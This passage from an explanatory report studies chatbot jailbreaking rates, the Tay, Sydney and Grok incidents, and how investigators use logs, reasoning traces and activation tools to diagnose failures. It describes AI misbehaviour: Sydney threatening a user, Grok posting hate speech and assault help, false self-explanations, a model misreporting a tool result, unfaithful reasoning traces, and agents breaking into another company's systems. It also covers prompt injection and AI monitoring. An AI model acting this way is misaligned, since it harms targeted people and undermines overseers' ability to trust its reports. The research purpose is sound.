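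None of the 28 admitted to wanting to cause harm. This is weak evidence that harmful motives are rare, because Inie and colleagues had looked for people who shared their methods openly, and they acknowledge that people would be unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) instead examined 4chan threads devoted to making sexual images of people without their consent, and found users discussing jailbroken general-purpose models.

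The best source on ordinary users is a survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), which screened 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these, 231 (just over a quarter) had deliberately tried to get something the chatbot had refused. They made up about two-thirds of those who remembered a refusal, so pushing back seems to be a normal reaction.

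Their reasons split almost evenly among entertainment (121 people), testing the limits (129) and getting particular information (120), and some people gave more than one. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The survey did not establish what information people wanted, so those seeking it could have had both harmless and harmful aims. It also counted attempts of any kind, including just asking again, and did not measure whether they worked.

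The conversation collections suggest that some people jailbreak chatbots to get sexual content, a motive that interviewees rarely mentioned. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat, and appeared in 62% of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. It probably makes up a smaller share of all disallowed requests, because the tool checked for sexual, violent and hateful text but not for requests about hacking or fraud.

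### Providers' misuse reports

Providers have much better records than any outside researcher, but they choose what to publish. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), about ten times the 1.1 million it reported for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). Jailbreaking did not necessarily grow tenfold, because the company also bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from unsupported countries, and the totals depend on how many users it has and how hard it looks for violations. The totals also leave out people whose jailbreaks go unnoticed.

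Threat reports describe a few cases in much more detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a network that used ChatGPT to run a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* covers a similar report from September 2026, in which two people whom Anthropic described as undergraduates used AI agents against about fifty organisations. Companies pick such cases because they are striking, so the number of cases is a poor guide to how common misuse is.

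Misuse does not always involve a jailbreak, either. In another of Anthropic's cases, a single subscriber had Claude do the engineering for a surveillance platform. Much of that work may have looked like ordinary programming, which the model would have had no reason to refuse. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, but a user's upload or request can lead to a report even if every safeguard works.

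### How common successful jailbreaks are

None of these sources supports a reliable estimate of the jailbreaking rate for a current commercial chatbot. The conversation collections come closest, and the table gives the rates calculated from their counts.

| Conversations | Counted as attempts | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, seven known prompts only | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Llama 2 13B Chat | 2.8% | 0.2% |
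| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Claude 2 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, GPT-4 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna 33B | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Six collections, pooled by Creo and colleagues | 5.0% | 1.6% |

Vicuna had no safety training, so most of the "successful" jailbreaks against it had no safeguards to bypass. The pooled figure includes conversations with models like it. For models with safeguards, the estimates range from 0.2% to 1.5% of conversations.

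Even these rates only measure flagged text. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as an attempt if the moderation tool flagged something the user wrote, and as a success if it flagged something the model wrote. This method can count a violent scene in a novel as a successful jailbreak, and may miss a working jailbreak for malicious code. The rates also depend on the tool. In WildChat, one tool flagged 8.1% of users' messages and another flagged 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both.

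Small errors can greatly distort a count of something rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations contain a successful jailbreak, and a tool catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones, so the apparent rate will be about 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

The survey's figure of one user in four is compatible with rates this low because it counts everyone who has ever tried a jailbreak. If a quarter of users tried in 1% of their conversations, only 0.25% of all conversations would contain an attempt, and fewer would contain a successful one.

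All the conversations in the table are also at least two years old. Developers have since added classifiers, as CNAS describes, and both users and their requests have changed. A provider could produce a far better estimate by having trained reviewers read a random sample of its logs, because it knows what its users typed and what it meant to block.

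## Case reports of hostile output from public chatbots

A provider can trace a hostile reply through its logs, but outsiders have to rely on screenshots, archived threads and the company's own account, which may be incomplete or self-serving. For a few incidents, these sources are still good enough to compare what users did, what the chatbot produced, how the company explained it, what outsiders disputed and what action the company took first.

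Most of the recent incidents involve Grok, partly because it answers in public. Anyone on the social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a reply that other users can read. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes people asking it to settle arguments. Most other chatbots answer in private, where a similar failure might leave only a few screenshots. The long list of Grok incidents is therefore weak evidence that Grok fails more often than its competitors.

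### Tay and Sydney

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon found that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and some made it post racist and sexist abuse. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a research executive at the company, apologised and attributed the posts to a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability, which he did not describe.

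Many of the worst posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay were phrases that users had told it to repeat. Repeating a phrase requires no learning, although people often describe Tay as a machine that learned racism from Twitter. Reporters also found offensive replies to ordinary questions, including one about whether a comedian was an atheist. Without Microsoft's records, nobody outside the company could tell whether those replies came from Tay's original training material or from what users had recently typed.

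"Sydney" was the internal name of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It ran on a large language model from OpenAI, so it was much closer to today's chatbots than Tay was. The journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours asking it about topics such as its hidden desires, and it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users got hostile replies with less prompting. Bing argued with one user who wanted film times, insisting that the year was still 2022. When a student, Marvin von Hagen, asked what it thought of him, it searched the web, found that he had published its system prompt, and threatened him.

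Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the tone of the person it was talking to. The company's first major restriction limited conversations to five turns. Microsoft's explanation fits Roose's conversation well, but it fits the argument about the year less well because Bing made its mistake near the start.

### Grok in May 2025

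In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies to users who had not raised the subject. One had asked about the players of a New York basketball team, according to *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, a Wall Street Journal report (Saeedy, 2025).

When people ask about different things and all get the same irrelevant claim, the fault is probably in something their conversations share, such as the system prompt. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is hard to make a model spread one person's ideology quickly. He suspected that someone had simply put text about South Africa in front of users' messages.

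xAI's explanation was similar. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company adds that the change had circumvented its review process. xAI reversed the change, promised further checks on its employees and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

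Hardly anyone disputes that an operator's instruction caused these replies, but xAI did not disclose who wrote it or why. In a similar incident in February, Grok stopped using sources that accused Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI co-founder publicly said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone. Two such changes in three months suggest that xAI had weak control over its prompt, whoever made them.

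The confirmed cause, a prompt change, also may not explain everything Grok got wrong that week. Grok had separately questioned the Holocaust's death toll, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the prompt change was responsible. An investigator who finds one fault still has to check whether it explains each bad reply.

### Grok in July 2025

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". By 6 July the company had rewritten the prompt it published on GitHub. According to Saeedy, the new prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them well. Late on 7 July an update changed Grok's instructions again, this time by accident, and on 8 July Grok posted hateful and threatening replies for hours.

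Grok praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in an old video game. In one thread, it accused an X user of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and treated the user's surname as evidence against Jews in general. The accusation was probably false. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what seems to be the video of the woman pictured in the thread to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods. The account Grok named appeared to have no connection with her.

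In other replies, Grok gave users what they had asked for. One account requested help breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota, and assaulting him, and Grok provided it. More users joined in, and Stancil told Saeedy that there were "hundreds and hundreds" of posts about attacking him. Saeedy describes these as undisguised requests, of a kind that safety training should have taught the model to refuse.

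#### xAI's experiments on the instructions

In a statement on X, xAI (2025) traced the posts to an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that handles the input before the model receives it. The update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July and restored 11 instructions that xAI had stopped using. The company disabled Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 PM the next day, so the update was live for just over 16 hours.

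xAI's staff ran what they called "ablations and experiments" to find out which instructions contributed to the hostile replies. In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and check whether the fault goes away. With a prompt, they can remove one instruction at a time and give the model the same posts as before. If the hostile replies stop, the missing instruction probably helped cause them.

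xAI identified three lines of Grok's instructions. The first was to be blunt and not worry about offending politically correct people. The second was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. The third was to answer like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put being engaging above its values, and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread when it should have refused to go along with them.

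This mechanism is plausible. Sydney had sometimes copied its users' tone without being told to, and Grok's operator had instructed it to copy the tone of strangers. That instruction in effect gave the posts in a thread some authority, so a hateful post could shape the reply without containing any instructions or being mistaken for a message from the operator.

Removing instructions is a good way to test whether they caused the hostile replies, because the model and the posts stay the same while the prompt changes. But xAI published only its conclusion. It did not disclose how many threads it used, how many times it ran each one, or how often Grok's replies were still hostile with each line missing. The number of runs matters because a single reply without hostility would be weak evidence that the missing line was the cause.

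Instructions can also interact. If either of two lines is enough to cause the fault, removing them one at a time won't stop it, so neither will appear to be a cause. If the fault needs both, removing either one will stop it. Including or omitting each of eleven instructions gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, and running every combination ten times on each of 50 threads would take about a million replies. That is a lot for an outside researcher but not for a company whose bot answers the public all day. xAI may have tested some combinations, since its description of the experiments doesn't rule that out.

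The company described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", which goes too far if it was meant to clear the model of blame. None of the 11 instructions mentions Jews, Hitler or violence, so that material must have come from the posts Grok was reading or from the model's training. A model with more robust safety training might only have become rude when given the same instructions. The most likely explanation is that the instructions triggered the failure and the model's safety training was too weak to prevent it.

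Outsiders could check only part of this account. One of the 11 instructions, about not deferring to mainstream authority or media, matches text that Saeedy found in the prompt xAI published in May, which supports the claim that old instructions had come back. But Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about politically correct people, one of the three that xAI blamed, does not appear in the published history. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically, because its manual process had evidently missed something.

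Many people at first blamed the line from 6 July about politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted it from the published prompt on the night of 8 July, but xAI's statement doesn't discuss it. According to The Decoder, the revised prompt again encouraged politically incorrect statements if empirical evidence supported them. It seems unlikely that xAI would have kept such a line if its own tests had shown it to be the main cause. Outsiders could no longer run a clean comparison because xAI had changed other parts of the prompt and, as PBS notes, Musk had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July.

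#### Whether users provoked the posts

On 9 July, before xAI had published its findings, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which had left it open to manipulation. This explanation fits the posts about Stancil well, since users had asked for them. It may also fit replies in threads already full of antisemitic jokes.

The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified". TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports his example, one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges, in which Grok was the first to post anything bigoted and carried on while several users objected. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and NBC News' *xAI's Grok offers political explanations for why it was pulled offline* are consistent with his account,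 as both describe some of the replies as unprompted. Grok normally replies when someone tags it, so "unprompted" here means that nobody had asked for bigotry. These reports may partly rely on the same few threads, so they may not be independent confirmation.

Johnston's example refutes Musk's summary of xAI's account, that Grok only gave users what they wanted. It also casts doubt on xAI's explanation that Grok was matching the tone of the thread, because the thread contained no hatred at the start and the objections should have softened Grok's later replies. But the instruction to be blunt, another part of xAI's account, could still have produced the first post, as could a fault in the model.

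Grok's input may have included search results or other posts by the same user, which Johnston could not have seen in the thread. xAI also deleted many of the replies, making the exchanges harder to re-examine. TechCrunch reports that Grok was posting about Hollywood's "Jewish executives" soon after Musk's announcement on 4 July, but the update cannot have caused anything Grok posted before late on 7 July. Checking the logs could resolve this timing problem.

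Stanford law professor Nate Persily said in The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) that the bigger question might be whether Grok's rants came from mass prodding by users or from flawed instructions. The evidence suggests that both contributed, in proportions that varied by post.

#### The shutdown and the published prompt

xAI began by deleting posts and restricting Grok to replying with images. In its first statement, which PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) reproduces, the company claimed to have acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It did not explain how. It later gave "increased abusive usage" as the reason for disabling the replies altogether, which puts the emphasis on users even though the same statement blames xAI's own instructions for the behaviour.

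After finding the cause, xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding code and simulated the threads that had triggered the hostile replies to confirm that Grok no longer responded the same way. The simulation is a sensible check on a repair, but it covers only failures that had already happened. xAI had described extensive testing before each release, including tests of Grok's prompt against the kinds of people who use X. It did not say whether the 7 July update had passed those tests or bypassed them.

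The company also published the new prompt, which included instructions for Grok to assume that the media and posts on X were biased and to avoid engaging with users who were trying to provoke it. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders see what the operator intended, although the missing line shows that the published version may differ from the one in use. The discussion of patching covers how long such edits keep working.

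A few days later, Grok used the nickname "MechaHitler" again, for a different reason. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found jokes about "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, which also covers Grok 4's habit of searching for Musk's opinions, discussed in the section on reasoning traces. The main cause this time was retrieved text, which stemmed from news coverage of the earlier failure, so deleting the old instructions could not have prevented it. xAI changed the prompt again.

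### Abusive replies on request in March 2026

In early March 2026, X users started asking Grok for vulgar, unrestrained comments. Harris (2026), in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, reports that Sky News analysed the public replies and found racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. Grok had also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. When an account with Celtic branding asked for an attack on Rangers, the rival Glasgow football club, Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 disaster at the club's Ibrox stadium.

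Users clearly asked for offensive text, so provocation is hardly in dispute here, as it was in July 2025. It is less clear whether they jailbroke Grok, because xAI promotes it as a chatbot with a rebellious streak and may not have meant to block such replies. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts about religion* calls it "intentionally edgy". If xAI wanted Grok to be crude on request but not racist, the users got past a safeguard. If xAI had never made that distinction, the fault lay more with its design than with any weakness in Grok's refusals.

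Sky News saw a few requests for vulgar comments that got no reply, and Harris suggests that xAI may have programmed Grok not to respond to certain terms. The missing replies could also have other causes, such as a technical fault. If xAI was blocking particular words, the defence was narrow, because users could ask for the same abuse in other words.

The request for vulgarity also doesn't explain why Grok falsely blamed supporters for the 97 deaths at Hillsborough, a claim that inquests had rejected in 2016. A post can be vulgar about a football club without being false. Grok seems to have responded to a request about style by dropping accuracy as well. It may also have repeated a falsehood from its training data, where the original accusation probably appears many times.

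The UK government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". X deleted the ones Sky News had reported to it but had announced no change to its safeguards by 8 March. Business Today (2026) reported that X's safety teams were investigating. Musk's public comment during the controversy, "only Grok speaks the truth", did not explain the cause.

The evidence comes from fewer independent sources than the coverage suggests. Elliott, in *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*, gives much the same facts as Harris, often in the same words. The OECD lists the case in its database of AI incidents as *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (2026), but labels its summary as AI-generated. The best evidence is still the set of public replies that Sky News examined.

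When users complained about the Hillsborough post, Grok replied that football supporters are not a protected group under UK hate speech law and that it had only produced exaggerated banter on request. This reply does not show what xAI allowed, because a model can write a justification for almost any text already in the conversation.

### Text from users' profiles in August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Grok posted a baseless accusation that Elon Musk had committed a serious crime, along with a call for his assassination. Users had got it to repeat text from their own X profiles, IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article from the technology site Futurism, gives the same explanation. Users had done much the same with Tay ten years earlier, but by typing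 the words into the conversation.

The "prompt-injection glitch" that news reports gave as the cause was Grok's own explanation, which it offered after the posts had spread, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). A chatbot's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence, because the model normally can't inspect the provider's logs and may just produce something that sounds likely. Grok had earlier told some users that the events of July 2025 never happened, as The Intercept (2025) reported. When X suspended Grok's account for about 20 minutes a few weeks after those events, Grok posted several different reasons for the suspension.

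In this case the explanation was at least partly right. Grok's software had combined trusted instructions with text that any user could edit, which meets Willison's definition of prompt injection. But the users knew what was in their profiles and wanted Grok to post it, so the case also resembles a jailbreak. The word "glitch" is also misleading, because the model appears to have done what its users asked.

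xAI had reason to know that profiles were a risk. In 2024 a security researcher warned the company that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. A user can edit some of these details, so an attacker could get text into the part of the input with the most authority. xAI closed all the researcher's reports as "Informational", according to Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. The software may well have changed by 2026, so this is evidence of an earlier warning and not proof that users exploited the same flaw.

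The posts also raise doubts about the check that xAI said it had added in July 2025. A filter applied to finished posts can work regardless of where the words came from, and a call to kill a named person should be among the easier things to catch. Either the filter covered only hate speech, it missed these posts, or xAI had changed it before they appeared.

### Assigning the causes

These reports can't show how often a chatbot produces hostile output. People share the most shocking replies and rarely post dull ones, and some replies are deleted. Even a full count of hostile posts wouldn't give a rate without the total number of replies. Five hundred hostile posts would be 5% of 10,000 replies but 0.05% of a million. Only X could work out the rate for the 16 hours in July 2025.

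Case reports are better evidence of cause, but outsiders can usually check only the visible thread, where they can see whether a user asked for abuse. To test an explanation such as xAI's, they would also need the exact prompt, everything the software retrieved and access to the same version of the model. The table therefore gives the most likely causes on the public evidence and marks where people still disagree or the company has left the question open.

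| Case | Likeliest main cause | Other likely causes | Disputed or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | User manipulation | Model error | Partly: some offensive replies followed ordinary questions |
| Sydney, 2023 | Model error | User manipulation and retrieved text in some conversations | Partly: Microsoft emphasised long conversations, but some trouble began early |
| Grok, May 2025 | Operator instruction | None established | Only who changed the prompt, and why |
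| Grok, July 2025 | Operator instruction | User manipulation, text from X threads and model error | Yes: Musk emphasised users, but some posts appear unprovoked |
| Grok, March 2026 | User manipulation | Operator's design and model error | Yes: it is unclear what xAI meant to block |
| Grok, August 2026 | User manipulation through retrieved text | Weak checks on finished posts | Partly: the "glitch" explanation came from Grok |

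## What reasoning traces and logs reveal about a failure

Reasoning traces and logs contain much of what the public threads from the Grok incidents don't show, so an investigator who has them can test possible causes instead of guessing from the chatbot's reply.

### The steps of a diagnosis

Suppose the garden shop's assistant has recommended a pellet that poisons dogs. A screenshot contains almost none of the information the investigator needs, so the investigator starts by recovering from the logs exactly what the model received, including that day's system prompt, the earlier messages and any web pages the software added. The investigator also needs the model's version and its sampling settings, which control how much its answers vary.

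The next step is to replay the input many times. If the bad advice appears in 20% of runs, five runs have a 33% chance of missing it (0.8⁵), and 20 runs have about a 1% chance. The replays also provide a baseline failure rate for judging later changes.

Investigators can replay a failure only while the model is available. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), outside investigators received about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. So the investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not rerun any of it with one detail changed.

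The investigator then reads the trace for possible causes, such as the assistant favouring the house brand or misreading a label. To test a possible cause, the investigator changes one element at a time, perhaps a line of the system prompt or a retrieved page, and compares the failure rate with the baseline. xAI did this with Grok's instructions in July 2025.

Finally, the investigator has to confirm the suspected cause. If an instruction to promote the house brand caused the bad advice, adding that instruction to a clean prompt should produce bad advice about other products too. Records that the model did not write, such as a list of software changes, can also help confirm the cause.

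| Step | What outsiders can do | What needs the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the input | Save the conversation and any published system prompt | Retrieve hidden instructions, retrieved text, settings and model version |
| Replay it | Send the same messages in a fresh conversation | Rerun the identical input on the same version |
| Read the trace | Read whatever the product displays | Read the full text |
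| Change one element | Reword their own messages | Edit the system prompt or search results |
| Confirm the cause | Predict how the chatbot will answer new questions | Check change records and training data |

Outsiders can do much more with an open-weight model because they control the whole input and can read the activations, but they usually lack the training data.

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research newsletter, describes an exercise that shows how much access matters. Researchers trained a model to hide an objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with only an ordinary paying customer's access failed. According to the newsletter, the causes of a real failure may be harder to find because they may be spread more thinly through training.

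### Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed in its visible trace that the model searched for what Elon Musk had said about some contested questions before answering them. On 11 July, Willison reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

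Willison knew of two other people who had seen the same kind of search. In a fourth person's run, Grok looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". An investigator who saw only one run could therefore have wrongly concluded that Grok always did the first kind of search or that it never did.

Willison asked Grok to print its system prompt, the most obvious possible cause, and the text did not mention Musk. It instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, which is nearly the opposite of checking one person's opinion. He also asked for the instructions for Grok's search tool, and they did not mention Musk either. Both texts came from the model, so they could have been incomplete. But the prompt allowed Grok to disclose its instructions to anyone who explicitly asked, and Willison took this as a sign that xAI was not trying to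 hide them.

Willison then changed his question from whom Grok supported to whom "one" should support. This time, despite the request for a one-word answer, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. He reports only one run with the new wording, so chance could explain some of the difference. Still, the result fits his best guess, which is that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so consulted Musk's views when a user asked for its own opinion. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

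The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and US immigration, but none when someone asked about the best type of mango. Grok apparently searched for Musk's views only when a question called for a political or social judgement.

xAI reached much the same conclusion as Willison. On 13 July it added a note to the prompt saying that this was not how a truth-seeking AI should form its preferences, and that it was working on a fix to the model itself. Two days later it explained that Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then searched for the views of xAI or Musk in order to align itself with the company. The immediate fix was another edit to the prompt. As Willison found in the published changes, xAI told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of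 Grok.

The trace is very good evidence that the searches happened, because it included the queries, and Willison's shared link listed the pages and posts they returned. It is weaker evidence of why they happened. In the trace, Grok gave Musk's influence as the reason for checking his views and did not mention aligning itself with the company. The trace also doesn't prove that Musk's posts determined the answer. Only xAI could test that, by replaying the question with different posts in the search results. The fix doesn't confirm the cause either, because an instruction to ignore Musk's views might stop the searches whatever had prompted them.

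### Why a chatbot's own account is weak evidence

When people ask a chatbot why it gave a bad answer, it usually offers a reason. Some of the relevant information may be in its input, such as the system prompt, which it can copy out. But it normally has no access to its training data, the logs or the activations behind an earlier reply, so it can only write something plausible about them. A leading question such as "Who told you to say that?" makes a confession more likely, even if it is false.

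In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa and told users that its system prompt had instructed it to accept the claim as real and raise it even in unrelated replies. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats this account but warns that Grok is not a reliable source. xAI did not disclose the wording of the change, so outsiders could not check the account against it. The account is consistent with Grok's earlier posts, but Grok could have inferred such an instruction from users' complaints.

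A chatbot's explanations of its own behavior are sometimes right. In February 2025, Grok's replies to users correctly described its instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

One way to check whether a supposed instruction is real is to ask the chatbot for the exact text in several fresh conversations, using neutral wording. The answers should be nearly identical if the chatbot is copying a real instruction, but will probably vary if it is making one up. Even an exact copy does not prove that the instruction caused the failure.

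### Whether traces state the real causes

A reasoning trace is also written by the model, so it could be a plausible but false account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. They often test this by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

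With rates this low, an investigator can conclude little from what a trace leaves out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a line in the system prompt caused a reply. If a real cause appears in the trace 25% of the time and a false one never does, the line's absence lowers that probability only to 43%.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares reasoning traces with final answers. It tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 wrong answers that matched the hint. In 55.4% of them, the trace showed the hint's influence but the final answer did not, so anyone who saw only the answer would have missed it. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Some of the wrong answers may have matched the hint by chance, since a model guessing wrongly among four options would pick the hinted one a third of the time.

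Another method is to alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers shortened, reworded or added mistakes to the reasoning of Claude models. If the reasoning is made wrong and the answer stays the same, the answer probably did not depend on it. The faithfulness of the reasoning varied by model and task.

Models can also fail to mention a strong influence on their answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Normally it always gave one, but when the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This was a toy test, and small changes to the prompt could alter the result.

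A trace can be useful without being fully faithful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given the trace catch more misbehaviour than monitors given only the model's actions, and that longer traces are usually more informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several competing companies, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

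More recent evidence suggests that they were right to call it fragile. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though OpenAI acknowledges that the indirect measures it used are imperfect.

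Developers may be able to slow this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models to include as much information about their output as possible in their reasoning. This largely restored traces that other training had made less informative. In models without that damage, it improved predictions of behavior on three safety benchmarks. Until developers use such methods widely, an investigator should treat a trace as a source of leads and test each lead by changing the input.

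### Searching large sets of transcripts

A single transcript can help explain one failure, but finding out how often the failure occurs and what the cases have in common may require searching millions. Keyword searches are quick but work only if the investigator already knows what to look for. Searching for "MechaHitler" would find many of Grok's posts from July 2025, but polite, dangerous advice about slug pellets might contain no distinctive word to search for.

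A language model can read transcripts for meaning instead. AISI built such a monitor to look for cheating in its tests of AI models. The team revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. If a monitor finds 80 real cases and misses 20% of all cases, the true total is about 100. The miss rate is uncertain because the cases people find by hand may be the easiest to spot.

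OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers that check the traffic of the company's internal agents: probes of the model's activations, then a model that reviews the transcript, an agent that investigates, and finally people. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

After finding a set of failures, the investigator can compare them with similar conversations that went well. If the failures share a web page or software version that the successful conversations lack, that feature is a good candidate for a controlled replay. It may still be a coincidence, particularly if the investigator compared hundreds of features.

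### Turning internal activity into text

A provider can also examine the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool for this at Anthropic, called a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model, the verbaliser *V*, turns an activation *h* into a written description. Another copy, the reconstructor *R*, tries to recover the original activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

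error = ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation. The tools in the study recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The formula does not require a description to be true, so the team checked its conclusions by other means.

An investigation of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, followed most of the steps of a full diagnosis. One prompt mentioned vodka, but that did not seem to be why the model answered in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached the word, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language well before the model began writing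 in it.

The team suspected that the cause was faulty training examples, whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. It later found such examples in the data. Retraining the model without them would be a stricter test, but finding them is strong evidence because the team had predicted they would be there. An outsider could have tried the word swap on a released model but not searched the training data.

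The tool also helped explain why Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported results. In one test, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that. They mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. A separate method for tracing influences inside the model also indicated that it had relied on its own calculation.

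The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the transcript. Investigators can catch these by checking the text, but they cannot check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way. The team found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated investigator looked for the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. The investigator found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with a tool that describes the model's activations in text, and less than 3% of the time without it. Even with the tool, most attempts failed. The tool also takes a lot of compute to run, because it generates hundreds of tokens about each activation.

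Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring what models do not write down. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are better suited to suggesting causes that an investigator can test.

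### Hidden traces and private logs

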